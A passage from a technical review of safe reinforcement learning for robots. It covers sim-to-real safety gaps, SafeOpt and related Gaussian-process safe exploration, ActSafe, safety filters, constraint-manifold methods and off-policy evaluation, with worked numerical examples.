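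The team also tested RAMU, an earlier robust method by Queeney and Benosman that plans for unfavourable outcomes when it estimates future reward and cost. With its default settings, it followed the commands on the Go1 in 12 ± 4.8% of trials and fell in the rest. This result comes from one implementation, so it is weak evidence against planning for bad outcomes in general. RAMU was trained in a single simulator with no randomized parameters. *SPiDR* gives this as the probable reason for the falls and says that RAMU might transfer better if combined with domain randomization. On four simulated benchmark tasks, RAMU and SPiDR performed about equally well.

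The bound on excess cost suggests a simpler remedy, which is to train to a stricter limit without changing the cost itself. On the race car, this reduced the real cost but did not bring it within the original limit, even when the team set the training limit to zero. The training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the zero limit. A stricter limit also requires the same caution everywhere, even where the simulator is accurate, while the disagreement penalty applies mostly where the simulator's parameters matter.

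### Effects that every simulator omits

The penalty does not reflect errors that all the simulators share, such as the missing braking delay. After a tenth of a second of gentle braking, the robot is moving at 1.9 metres a second on all three simulated floors. A real robot is still moving at 2 metres a second because of the delay, but the penalty is zero.

The theory behind the method contains a term for such errors. If $D$ is the largest distance between any simulator's prediction and the real machine's behaviour, then with high probability

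$$D \;\le\; C_1 v + C_2\,\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{C_3}{n}} + \frac{C_4}{n},$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the real machine may differ from the average of the simulators, and $C_1$ to $C_4$ change only slowly with $n$. Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms but leaves $\varepsilon$ as it was. A larger weight $\lambda$ can compensate for $\varepsilon$ as long as the simulators disagree at least a little everywhere. In the gentle-braking example they agree completely, and no weight helps.

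The best evidence that the method can still cope with omitted effects comes from six tests that used one simulator for training and another for evaluation. In five of them, the second simulator varied quantities that training had held fixed, such as a robot's mass or the length of the pole. In the sixth, the team trained a simulated race car with a simple model that ignored the forces between tyres and ground, then tested it with a model that included those forces and detailed motor behaviour. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization broke the limit in all six tests, while the penalized policies stayed within it. On the race car, no other policies stayed within the limit. Widening the range of one randomized parameter, which governs how fast the car can drive, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make ordinary randomization safe.

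The race-car result probably occurred because the omitted effect and the randomized parameters matter in the same situations. Tyre forces matter most at high speed and in sharp turns, where differences in throttle response also make the simulators' predictions differ. The penalty makes the car drive more slowly, which reduces both problems, but it would not help with an effect that builds up during calm, predictable motion. For example, the Go2 overheated while walking steadily, and simulators without motor temperatures would have made the same predictions at every step.

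The weight $\lambda$ has to compensate for whatever the simulators leave out, and its size can't be determined in simulation alone. The team first measured the typical size of $v$ during training and chose a range of weights that made the penalty about as large as the cost. They then tested policies on the real robot, starting with the largest weight and reducing it until the measured cost came close to the limit. On the race car they compared weights of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and at 45 the car met the limit and still drove well.

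The first run on hardware is therefore safe only if the engineers start with a large enough weight, which they must judge from experience with the simulator. Tangri and Calliess, who compared the method with their own on simulated benchmarks, note that it needed a separately tuned penalty for each target environment. Reducing the weight also shrinks the safety margin. If the measured average equals the limit after five trials, the true average is about as likely to be above it as below. Engineers who stop at a larger weight keep some margin but lose some speed.

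### When task success transfers and safety does not

When a task involves contact, a policy can perform it equally well in simulation and on hardware, yet be dangerous only on hardware. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, warns that a policy may place objects accurately on the real robot while exceeding force limits. Suppose an arm sets down a cup and aims 5 millimetres below the table's surface. If the simulated contact has a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the arm presses with 10 newtons. If the real table and arm together have a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, it presses with 50. The cup ends up in the same place, so a test that checks only its position does not detect the difference in force.

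Kim and colleagues argue this but do not measure how often it happens, though they describe ways to measure it. In one evaluation, an attempt counts as a failure if the force exceeds 30 newtons for three consecutive sensor readings, even if the robot completes the task. What triggers this rule depends on the sensor's sampling rate. At 500 readings a second, an impact shorter than 4 milliseconds cannot trigger it, and at ten readings a second, a push could last 0.2 seconds without triggering it. Another measure is the share of contact time during which the robot presses too hard. Engineers would have to use the same force threshold and sampling rate in simulation and on hardware to compare the results meaningfully.

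*MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly measures how well safety transfers from simulation to hardware. It sets safety rules for household tasks, covering events such as spills, collisions and steps done in the wrong order, and checks them separately from task success. The paper tests the same three policies in simulation and on a Franka, a widely used research arm, in 12 matched settings with 30 attempts at each in both places. Task success in simulation correlated strongly with task success on the arm (0.91), but the rates of rule violations hardly correlated at all (0.09).

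The correlation was 0.88 for safe success, meaning attempts that succeeded without violations. This measure largely follows task success, because an attempt has to succeed to be counted. An engineer who looked only at safe success would therefore have missed the problem.

With 12 settings, the true correlation behind the 0.09 figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.6. If a policy breaks a rule in 20% of attempts, the rate measured over 30 attempts will typically be off by about 7 percentage points, which makes any pattern harder to see if the true rates are similar. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately. The policies were networks that turn images and instructions into movements, trained on demonstrations instead of by trial and error. Even so, the same number of attempts in the same scenes was enough to show a strong relationship for task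 success.

In Peng and colleagues' simulations, policies that had not been trained on the benchmark's tasks looked 78–83% safe, but they often failed to touch anything. When they did touch an object, they broke a rule 30–54% of the time. The same effect could distort a paired trial. If a policy transfers so badly that the real arm never reaches the cup, it will spill nothing, and its violation rate will be lower on hardware than in simulation. To avoid mistaking this for safety, engineers can also report violations as a share of the attempts in which the robot touched something.

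### Where simulation predicted safety well

Some paired trials found much closer agreement. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, with a limit on the average cost of the worst runs instead of all runs. After training, they calculated every action the network could choose if its sensor readings were off by up to a set amount. Their "safety rate", the share of tested states in which all of those actions stay within safety margins, was 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% over 500 real trials.

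Task success, however, fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% on hardware. At the simulated rate, 500 trials would have produced eight or nine failures, but there were 50. The two measures can diverge because the safety rate measures what the network might command, while a floor with poor grip affects what the robot does after the command. The policy's safety rate was also still 94.4% in simulated runs that ended in a collision, so it is a poor guide to how often collisions occur. The close agreement between the simulated and real safety rates is good evidence that the network remained insensitive to small sensor errors in the states the real robot visited, but much weaker evidence about how often the robot would hit something.

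In one test, a small quadrotor seems to have been safer in real flight than a simulation suggested. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) describes a policy whose deepest incursion into obstacles averaged 0.1 millimetres in the simulator where it learned. In a second simulator, with more realistic dynamics and separate flight-control software, the average rose to 18.8 millimetres over 100 flights, and the worst incursion was 97.1 millimetres. The researchers then flew the real drone on a tenth of the same test cases and recorded no incursions.

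In the second simulator, no incursion was deeper than 97.1 millimetres and the average over all 100 flights was 18.8, so at least 20 flights cut into an obstacle. If the real drone had failed on the same cases, ten cases picked at random would have missed all of the failures at most about one time in ten. The ten clean flights on the real drone are therefore mild evidence that the second simulator overstated the risk, unless the researchers happened to fly the easier cases. The paper's proposed remedy is to enlarge the obstacles during training by a margin that covers the incursions, and the engineers got a usable margin from the second simulator before they risked a drone.

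In both cases, safety means keeping a distance from obstacles, which simulators can represent more accurately than friction or contact force. Simulation and hardware results can still disagree on such tasks. Ordinary domain randomization failed on the race car, which also had to keep away from obstacles but drove fast enough for errors in its simulated motion to matter.

### Machines that change between trials

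A paired trial compares a simulator with one machine in one condition, and that condition can change within an hour. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) tested a cube-lifting policy on an SO-101, an inexpensive arm with five joints. The policy had learned in simulation by imitating demonstrations. With the arm below 45 °C, it succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts. The researchers heated the joints by working the arm under load. With the shoulder above 50 °C, the same policy succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts, and with both shoulder and wrist above 50 °C, in 14 of 20.

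If heat had made no difference, the chance of all five failures in the first comparison falling among the hot attempts would have been only about 2%. The difference between 15 and 14 is too small to show that a hot wrist made things worse. The experiment counted successful lifts, not dangerous events, so it does not establish that a hot arm is less safe. It does show that a perfect score on a cool machine can stop being accurate after ordinary work. An arm that responds more weakly or later than the policy requires could miss a stopping point as easily as it could drop a cube.

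Sagar and Senanayake also trained a small network to adjust the policy's commands according to the motors' temperature, current and voltage. With it, the arm succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts in each of the two hot conditions. The improvement of two or three lifts could be due to chance, but the approach has an advantage over domain randomization, which trains for all conditions at once, because the robot can measure its own temperature. In their simulations of overheated and overloaded motors, domain randomization did not improve on the original policy on average.

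Battery charge can have a similar effect. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that a motor's torque depends on the voltage it receives, and that battery voltage drops under load and varies with temperature and age. Simulators rarely include these voltage changes. A legged robot could pass its tests on a full battery but lack the torque to recover from a stumble once the battery has drained. The manufacturer's electronics may also limit current or smooth commands in ways that the engineers cannot inspect.

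Laboratories also add protections, such as the virtual walls mentioned by Aljalbout and colleagues, which keep a real robot inside a permitted area. Engineers commonly leave these walls out of the simulator. If the robot turns back at one during a paired trial, the trial tests the policy and the wall together. A robot that had no collisions in the laboratory might still collide in a customer's building without the wall. The race car and the quadrotor also relied on motion capture, in which cameras around the room track a robot's position far more precisely than most robots can track their own outside a laboratory.

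A single day of testing is also likely to miss the effects of wear. Sagar and Senanayake cite an earlier project in which a two-armed robot's success rate dropped sharply when researchers retested it some weeks after training. The researchers attributed the drop to wear in a few joints.

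## Mathematical methods for exploring without breaking a safety limit

A paired trial has to run a policy on the real robot to show that it is unsafe there. If a violation would wreck the robot, engineers have to work out which settings are unsafe without trying them. They can do this only by making assumptions about the machine, and *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) calls safe exploration without such assumptions an ill-posed problem. The usual assumption is that similar settings give similar results, so a run at one setting is evidence about nearby ones.

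### How SafeOpt chooses its trials

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, applies this assumption to the settings of a controller. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) adapts the method for robots. Engineers supply at least one setting they know to be safe, a measure of safety, and the minimum value allowed for that measure.

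The algorithm predicts the measure at untried settings with a *Gaussian process*. This is a statistical model that treats the unknown values at any group of settings as random numbers with a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel fixes how strongly the values at two settings are correlated, and the correlation falls as the settings move apart. From the runs so far, the model computes a prediction $m(a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(a)$ for every setting $a$. The error band reaches $\beta$ standard deviations to either side of the prediction. Each round then has four steps:

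1. Collect every setting whose pessimistic prediction, $m(a)-\beta\sigma(a)$, is at or above the threshold. These settings form the safe set.
2. Within the safe set, mark the settings that could still turn out to perform best.
3. Also mark the settings that could enlarge the safe set, meaning that a result at the top of their error band would let at least one new setting pass.
4. Run the robot at the marked setting with the widest error band, and update the model.

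The width of a setting's band is only a rough guide to how informative a trial there will be. If measurements at one setting are very noisy, its band stays wide even though further runs there reveal little. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) instead choose the safe setting whose result should reveal the most about whether some other setting is safe.

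### One round with a single gain

Suppose the wheeled robot drives to a mark 30 centimetres in front of a cabinet. A single number, the gain, sets how fast it drives for each metre still to go. A higher gain gets it there sooner but can make it overshoot. The safety measure is the smallest clearance from the cabinet during the run, and the threshold is zero. The engineers know that a gain of 1.0 is safe and want to try higher gains in steps of 0.1.

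Before any run, the model predicts a clearance of 0 for every gain, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. The correlation between two gains a distance $d$ apart is $\rho = e^{-d^2/(2\times 0.3^2)}$, and $\beta$ is 2. Leaving measurement noise aside, a first run at 1.0 with a clearance of 30 centimetres changes the predictions to

$$m = 30\rho, \qquad \sigma = 20\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

For a gain of 1.2, $\rho$ is 0.80, the prediction is 24.0 centimetres and the standard deviation is just under 12.0. The pessimistic prediction is barely above zero, so 1.2 passes and 1.3 does not. The robot tries 1.2 next because it has the widest band of the gains that pass, and a good result there would allow higher gains to pass. The robot overshoots slightly and leaves 26 centimetres.

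| Gain | Prediction after the run at 1.0 (cm) | Pessimistic prediction (cm) | Prediction after the run at 1.2 (cm) | Pessimistic prediction (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 1.1 | 28.4 | 15.4 | 29.4 | 26.3 |
| 1.2 | 24.0 | 0.1 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| 1.3 | 18.2 | −13.6 | 20.7 | 12.6 |
| 1.4 | 12.3 | −24.1 | 14.9 | −3.5 |

After the second run, 1.3 counts as safe to try, so it becomes the next trial. The robot has never driven at 1.4. The model already predicts about 15 centimetres of clearance there, but its uncertainty band is still too wide to allow a trial.

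### The first test on a real robot

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used the method to tune a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small commercial quadrotor. Two gains determined how far it tilted in response to its position error and its speed along one horizontal axis. Separate controllers handled the other directions. In each trial, the drone had to move one metre sideways, and the researchers scored five seconds of flight on position error, speed, tilt and control effort.

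The algorithm could choose among 10,000 pairs of gains, including positive ones that were certain to cause a crash. It started from a pair that kept the drone stable but made it fly poorly. The safety threshold had to be lower than that pair's score, because otherwise no neighbouring pair could have counted as safe. In 30 trials, the algorithm never chose a pair that scored below the threshold, and it found gains that gave a fast, smooth response. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, which uses the same kind of model without a safe set, would have begun with a positive pair that makes the drone unstable.

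By the earlier formula, thirty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. These trials were also not independent, because SafeOpt chose each pair based on the previous results. The comparison with the ordinary method is more persuasive, because that method's first choice would have failed.

In this experiment, a setting counted as safe if it scored well enough, on the assumption that an unstable drone would score badly. But a controller with a high gain can track a position well on average and still overshoot or exceed the limits of the motors. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore extended the method to several safety measures separate from performance, just as the formal problem separates cost from reward. A setting then has to pass every measure to count as safe.

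### From a few gains to a whole policy

SafeOpt has to compare complete settings, which is practical for two gains but not for a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers. ActSafe puts the error band around the machine's behaviour instead of the controller's score. It learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and keeps the set $\mathcal Q_n$ of all models that lie within the error band after $n$ episodes. A policy $\pi$ is acceptable if its expected cost stays within the limit $\ell$ under the worst of these models:

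$$\max_{f\in\mathcal Q_n} C_f(\pi) \le \ell .$$

ActSafe plans for the worst case over a set of models that the robot's own data can narrow. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the task. Among the policies that meet the safety limit in that worst case, it runs the one expected to visit the states and actions where the model is most uncertain. It then maximises reward, still using only policies that meet the limit in the worst case.

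In the braking robot example, a cautious run can show that a faster one is safe. While the friction coefficient could still be as low as 0.1, the robot has to keep to 0.99 metres a second, the earlier limit for stopping within half a metre. It brakes hard from that speed and stops in 8 centimetres. If the measurement is accurate to 2 centimetres and the floor is the same everywhere, the coefficient must be at least 0.48, so the next run can go at 2.2 metres a second.

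As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm keeps the average cost within the limit in every episode and comes close to the best policy it can safely reach after a finite number of episodes. Because the guarantee covers only the average cost, a single run can still exceed the limit. The number of episodes given by the proof grows with at least the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

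In simulations of a pendulum and of a cart with a pole, ActSafe used Gaussian processes and stayed within the safety limits throughout ten episodes of exploration. A version that used only the average prediction, without the error band, violated the limits. For tasks with camera images, ActSafe used several neural networks instead of Gaussian processes and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. It violated the limits much less often than competing methods, but the networks first needed 200,000 steps of data collected without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. At ten steps a second, that takes more than five and a half hours. On a real robot, an existing safe controller or a supervisor would have to keep the robot safe during that time.

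### Filters that correct each action

A safety filter corrects the learning algorithm's actions without changing the algorithm. The barrier-function filters introduced earlier limit how fast the safety margin $h$ may shrink. When the policy proposes an action that would break this limit, the filter typically solves a small optimization problem to find the closest permitted action.

For a robot whose speed responds at once to commands, $h$ can be the distance to the cabinet in metres. With $\alpha(h)=h$, the condition $\dot h\ge -\alpha(h)$ limits the approach speed in metres per second to at most the distance in metres. If the policy outputs 2 metres per second at a distance of 1.5 metres, the filter reduces the speed to 1.5 metres per second. At the same distance, it would leave a command of 1.2 metres per second unchanged.

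Designing a suitable $h$ is hard for a machine with many joints. *Reachability analysis* computes the boundary instead. It starts with the set of unsafe states, adds every state from which all available actions lead into the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. The final set therefore includes states from which an accident is unavoidable but still some way off. At 2 metres a second on the good floor, it contains all positions less than 0.34 metres from the cabinet. The filter leaves the policy's actions unchanged until the next one would lead into the set, and then substitutes an action that keeps the machine outside it.

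The result is the largest region in which the robot can remain safe, but the computation grows quickly with the number of quantities that describe the robot. With 100 values for each quantity, a grid has 10,000 points for a robot with one position and one speed, and $10^{24}$ points for a drone described by 12 quantities.

Both kinds of filter require a definition of the unsafe states and an accurate model of how actions change the state. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, point out that such models are often unavailable, and train a filter by reinforcement learning without one. A learner separate from the one that performs the task estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving as safely as possible afterwards. It receives a small reward at every safe step, which is larger further from the unsafe region, and a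 large penalty for entering that region. The filter allows the task policy's action if its value exceeds a threshold, and otherwise replaces it with the highest-value action.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a fixed penalty of 100 received 500 steps into a run would count for only 0.66 at the start, and the small rewards before it would outweigh it. Sue and colleagues make the penalty grow with time so that its discounted value at the start is always 100. If the values are learned perfectly, a threshold of zero then separates recoverable states from the rest. Learned values are never perfect, so engineers raise the threshold until the filter is cautious enough, and the proof of that separation no longer applies. In a simulated driving task, a filter with a threshold of about 67 avoided every violation.

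The hardware test used a soft robotic limb, whose bending is difficult to model. The filter used values learned in simulation and kept the real limb within a chosen region. This shows that such a filter can work without an exact model of the machine, but it does not test barrier functions or reachability, whose guarantees come from the model. The filter also had to learn from episodes that ended in the unsafe region, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a robot.

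Even a perfect filter does not ensure that the robot learns its task. According to As and colleagues, filtering can make exploration arbitrarily poor, since the filter may keep overriding actions that would have been informative. The Real-DRL system and recovery policies on legged robots also take over near danger, but they use a complete second controller.

### Moving only in permitted directions

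A filter corrects actions after the policy has chosen them. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, redefine the actions so that none of them breaks a limit. Their method, ATACOM, requires each limit as a formula $k(s)\le 0$. It adds an artificial quantity $z$, the room left before the limit, so that

$$k(s)+z=0 .$$

All safe combinations of $s$ and $z$ form a surface, the *constraint manifold*. A robot that moves only along this surface, in tangent directions, keeps the sum at zero. The method also reduces the speed at which $z$ can change to zero as $z$ approaches zero, so some room always remains.

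Suppose the tip of a robot arm is $z$ metres from the edge of a table and moving towards it. If $z$ changes at a rate of $z$ times an artificial control, a full action towards the edge, taken along the tangent direction, moves the tip at $z/\sqrt{1+z^2}$ metres a second. That is 0.71 at a distance of one metre, 0.10 at ten centimetres and 0.01 at one centimetre. An action parallel to the edge keeps its full speed. The learning algorithm can therefore try actions at random, and only the part of each movement directly towards or away from the edge is slowed. Because the same formula applies in both directions, the tip also moves away from the edge slowly at first.

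The controller has two more terms: one cancels any drift towards the limit, and the other pulls the robot back if a disturbance has pushed it off the surface. Liu and colleagues prove that violations stay bounded if the disturbance is bounded, which is a weaker guarantee than no violations.

Engineers have to give this method a model of how the robot moves and express the safety limits as smooth formulas, whereas SafeOpt learns where the limits are. The robot must not reach more limits at once than it has independent controls, so an arm with seven motors can be at seven limits at most. The motors must also be strong enough to carry out the correction, which the geometry does not ensure. However, the method does not need a safe starting policy, a backup controller, or to solve an optimization problem at every step.

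Liu and colleagues tested ATACOM on a real arm playing air hockey. Earlier versions had run only finished policies on real robots, but this arm kept learning during real play, and they report that it did so safely. The task suits the method well because the puck's bounces, which nobody can predict exactly, affect only the score as long as no safety limit depends on the puck. The method would be less suitable if a person leaned over the table, because the limit would then move in ways that no formula describes.

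### Finding a safe place to start

SafeOpt and ActSafe both start from a setting or policy that is already safe, and their proofs do not cover how to find one. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig suggest using a simulation or knowledge of the machine to find it, and As and colleagues suggest using a simulator or recorded demonstrations.

Starting from a policy trained in a simulator brings back the sim-to-real gap. For example, the race-car policies trained with ordinary domain randomization would have been unsafe starting points. Engineers can reduce this risk by starting with a baseline policy that has a long record on the machine, or by applying statistical tests to logged data before the first run.

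### When engineers misjudge smoothness

The error band determines which settings pass, and its width depends on a guess. In the theory behind SafeOpt, the multiplier is

$$\beta = B + \text{a term for measurement noise},$$

where $B$ must be at least as large as the *norm* of the true curve that relates settings to results. The norm is a single number that grows with the height of the curve and with how sharply it bends. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) adds that $\beta=B$ is enough when measurements are free of noise. The multiplier of 2 in the gain example is therefore valid only if the norm is at most 2.

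The two runs in that example imply a norm of at least 1.5, but no number of runs can give an upper limit, because the clearance could always drop sharply between two tested gains. The engineers also guessed the kernel, and if they had made its correlation reach twice as far, a gain of 1.4 would have passed after the first run alone.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) wrote that, as far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theoretical multiplier with a rule of thumb, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4. They tested this on an artificial curve with a known norm of 10, running the algorithm 10,000 times from random safe starts. With a constant of 2, it tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. With the theoretical formula and the correct norm, no runs were unsafe. When they gave the formula a norm of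 2.5 instead, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although the theory allows only about 100 when the norm is correct.

The figures come from one curve with a threshold only slightly below its average height, so a robot could violate its safety limit much less often. In another of their tests, with 100 curves, the error band for a constant of 2 missed part of the true curve in 27% of cases on average. The percentage varied greatly between curves, and an engineer with a new machine does not know which kind of curve it has.

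The quadrotor experiment also used a constant of 2. All 30 of its trials were safe, but the theorem does not explain why. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause argued that engineers can usually choose conservative values even if they cannot find exact ones. Fiedler and colleagues reply that nobody knows what norm would be conservative for a given machine, because there is no method for deriving one from ordinary engineering knowledge. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of algorithms that rely on a bound on this norm. ActSafe's proof assumes the same kind of bound.

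The smoothness assumption is most doubtful near the edge of stability, where it matters most. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an error that a controller multiplies by a fixed factor at every step. The error dies out if the factor is 0.9999 but grows without limit if it is 1.0001. After 100,000 steps, or 100 seconds at a thousand steps a second, the smaller factor has shrunk the error to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size, while the larger has made it 22,000 times as large. Runs well inside the stable range give little warning of this change.

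### Safer ways to set the error band

Fiedler and colleagues propose a method, LoSBO, that removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. Engineers state the steepest slope $L$ that the safety measure can have and the largest possible measurement error $E$. After measuring $y$ at setting $a$, the algorithm admits a setting $a'$ if

$$y - E - L\,|a'-a| \;\ge\; \text{threshold}.$$

In the gain example, the engineers might assume that clearance never changes by more than 10 centimetres per 0.1 of gain and that measurements are accurate to 2 centimetres. They can then try gains up to 1.2 after the first run, and 1.3 and 1.4 after the second. If both assumptions are true, no trial can be unsafe. The Gaussian process still chooses among the allowed settings, so a mistake in its smoothness settings can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

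The slope is still an assumption, and Tokmak and colleagues object that it is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Estimating it by experiment does not solve the problem, because those experiments would already have to be safe. But engineers can discuss the slope in centimetres, and may be able to derive a limit on it from the robot's top speed or its brakes.

Tokmak and colleagues instead estimate the norm as data come in. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random curves consistent with the measurements so far and takes a norm near the top of their range. A neural network trained on artificial examples can raise this estimate but not lower it. The estimate was too low for two of 200 artificial curves. On a curve with a true norm of 5, ordinary SafeOpt tried unsafe settings with the norm set to 1, and failed to find the best setting in the available trials with it set to 25. The new algorithm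 found the best setting within those trials without trying any unsafe ones.

Tokmak and colleagues also ran their method on a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motorized rotating arm has to keep upright. The method improved the balancing considerably and made no unsafe trial, but as with the drone, the test was small, with 30 rounds and only two controller settings to adjust. With the values they used, the proof guarantees a safe sequence of trials with a probability of only about 89%. It also assumes that the true curve resembles a random draw from the same source as the artificial ones, which they acknowledge is itself prior knowledge about the machine. An earlier method, *PACSBO* (2024), also estimates the norm from data.

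The 2023 work on online conformal prediction allows some violations, but adjusts the error band based on the results of earlier trials to keep the share of unsafe trials below a chosen level. This can suit a robot that survives an occasional fall, but not one working beside people.

### Conditions that change between trials

All the guarantees so far assume that a safe setting stays safe. SafeOpt treats its starting settings as permanently safe, so if the floor changes, it may return to a setting that now causes a collision. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with TVSafeOpt. TVSafeOpt's model gives less weight to old measurements, and the algorithm subtracts a margin for the most that the safety measure could have changed since the last step, so the safe set can shrink as well as grow.

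Suppose tyre wear can reduce the robot's clearance by up to 2 centimetres an hour. The pessimistic prediction for the gain of 1.3 was 12.6 centimetres of clearance. Without new measurements, that gain would still pass after six hours, but not after seven.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated station with three gas compressors, where demand and wear changed over time. TVSafeOpt wrongly listed 73.9% fewer unsafe settings as safe than SafeOpt did, but it also covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region, and the station ran less efficiently. The algorithms never tried many of the settings they listed as safe.

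The method needs a valid limit on the speed of change, which is plausible for tyre wear but not for a sudden change such as the waxing of a floor. A limit large enough to allow for waxing at every step could make the margin so wide that it excludes every setting, and the algorithm would stop. Li and colleagues offer a practical version without the explicit limit, but it relies on the Gaussian process alone to account for old data becoming invalid. The main proof still requires a bound on the norm. Other researchers restart exploration from a backup policy when they detect a change, though Li and colleagues warn that the detection may fail or come too late.

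### Why a cautious learner can get stuck

An overly wide error band can stop exploration. If the engineers in the gain example had chosen a multiplier of 5 instead of 2, even a gain of 1.1 would have had a negative pessimistic prediction after the first run. The algorithm could then only have repeated the run at 1.0, learning nothing new. Fiedler and colleagues describe the same effect for norms that are far too large, so engineers cannot choose an enormous value just to be safe.

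A learner with an accurate error band can also miss the best setting if an unsafe region separates it from the starting point. For example, gains from 1.0 to 1.4 might be safe, gains from 1.5 to 1.7 might make the robot sway into the cabinet, and gains above 1.8 might be safe again and much faster. SafeOpt expands from its starting point through neighbouring settings, so it never reaches the faster ones. Its proofs therefore guarantee only the best *safely reachable* setting. Some later variants look for separate safe regions. One of them, GoSafe, depends on a backup controller taking over in time to keep the robot safe.

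A large number of parameters can also be an obstacle. SafeOpt usually works on a grid, and the quadrotor's 10,000 pairs came from 100 values for each of two gains. Eight gains at the same resolution would need $10^{16}$ combinations, so engineers have to use a coarser grid, where even the nearest neighbours of a tested setting may be too far away to pass the safety check. In Tokmak and colleagues' simulations of robots with six and eight adjustable parameters, SafeOpt hardly explored, even with a small assumed norm. Their own algorithm, which divides the space around each tested setting into small regions with finer grids, found improvements.

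Finally, a learner may stop expanding because doing so earns no immediate reward. A robot that drives slowly to the far door every time earns a steady reward, but it earns nothing for testing its brakes, even though the test might allow it to go twice as fast. ActSafe therefore begins by exploring without a task. In simulated navigation tasks where the robot earned a reward only at the goal, As and colleagues found that ActSafe did far better than a version that pursued reward from the start. ActSafe exceeded the cost limit once, in one of the tasks.

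## Testing a new policy on data from an older, safe one

Some robots have already run for months under a safe policy. Under certain conditions, engineers can use those records to estimate how often a new policy would hit something before it ever controls the robot, a method called off-policy evaluation. It doesn't require measuring friction or assuming smoothness, but the old policy must sometimes have taken the actions that the new one would take often.

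### Reweighting the old records

Suppose the wheeled robot passes a sofa once per crossing and can either swing wide or cut close. The baseline policy cuts close with probability 0.1. The candidate, the new policy under test, would do so with probability 0.5. The log contains 1,000 crossings under the baseline.

| Choice at the sofa | Recorded crossings | Collisions | Weight | Weighted collisions |
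|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut close | 100 | 8 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 40 |
| Swing wide | 900 | 9 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 5 |

The baseline collided on 1.7% of crossings. Weighting each collision by the candidate's probability of the recorded action divided by the baseline's gives a total of 45, which puts the candidate's estimated collision rate at 4.5%. If the limit on the collision rate is 3%, the candidate probably exceeds it. This is uncertain because most of the estimate comes from eight collisions, and its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points.

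This technique is called *importance weighting*, or importance sampling. It doesn't need a model of the room because a close pass is equally likely to end in a collision whichever policy chose it, so the unknown physical probabilities cancel in the ratio.

A real crossing involves many decisions, and their weights multiply. If $\pi$ is the baseline and $\tilde\pi$ the candidate, the weight after step $t$ is

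$$\rho_{0:t}=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)},$$

and the candidate's expected cost equals the average of $\sum_t \gamma_c^t\,\rho_{0:t}\,c_t$ over the baseline's runs. A collision at step $t$ is weighted only by the actions up to that step, since later actions cannot have caused it.

### Why the candidate has to stay close to the baseline

Suppose the robot passes ten sofas and cuts close at every one. Each close pass multiplies the run's weight by five, giving a weight of $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million. The candidate would make such a run about once in a thousand crossings, but the baseline makes one only once in ten billion. If ten close passes in a row always ended in a crash, these runs would add 0.1 percentage points to the candidate's collision rate, yet almost no log would contain one. If a log did, that run would dominate the estimate.

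As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of recorded runs by the average squared weight gives roughly how many runs of the candidate itself would be equally informative. The table uses this rule to show the loss of information for a baseline that cuts close with probability 0.1 at every decision.

| Candidate's probability of cutting close | Recorded runs per equivalent run, 10 decisions | 100 decisions |
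|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 38,000 |
| 0.5 | 27,000 | more than $10^{44}$ |

Even a log with plenty of variety does not make importance weighting reliable over long runs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the example of a baseline that acts completely at random. A moderately large log from it should contain enough information to evaluate any policy, but if the candidate policy is deterministic, the variance of importance weighting still grows exponentially with the length of the run. With two possible actions at each step, about one random run in a million matches such a candidate for 20 steps, and a machine that makes ten decisions a second makes 100 in ten seconds.

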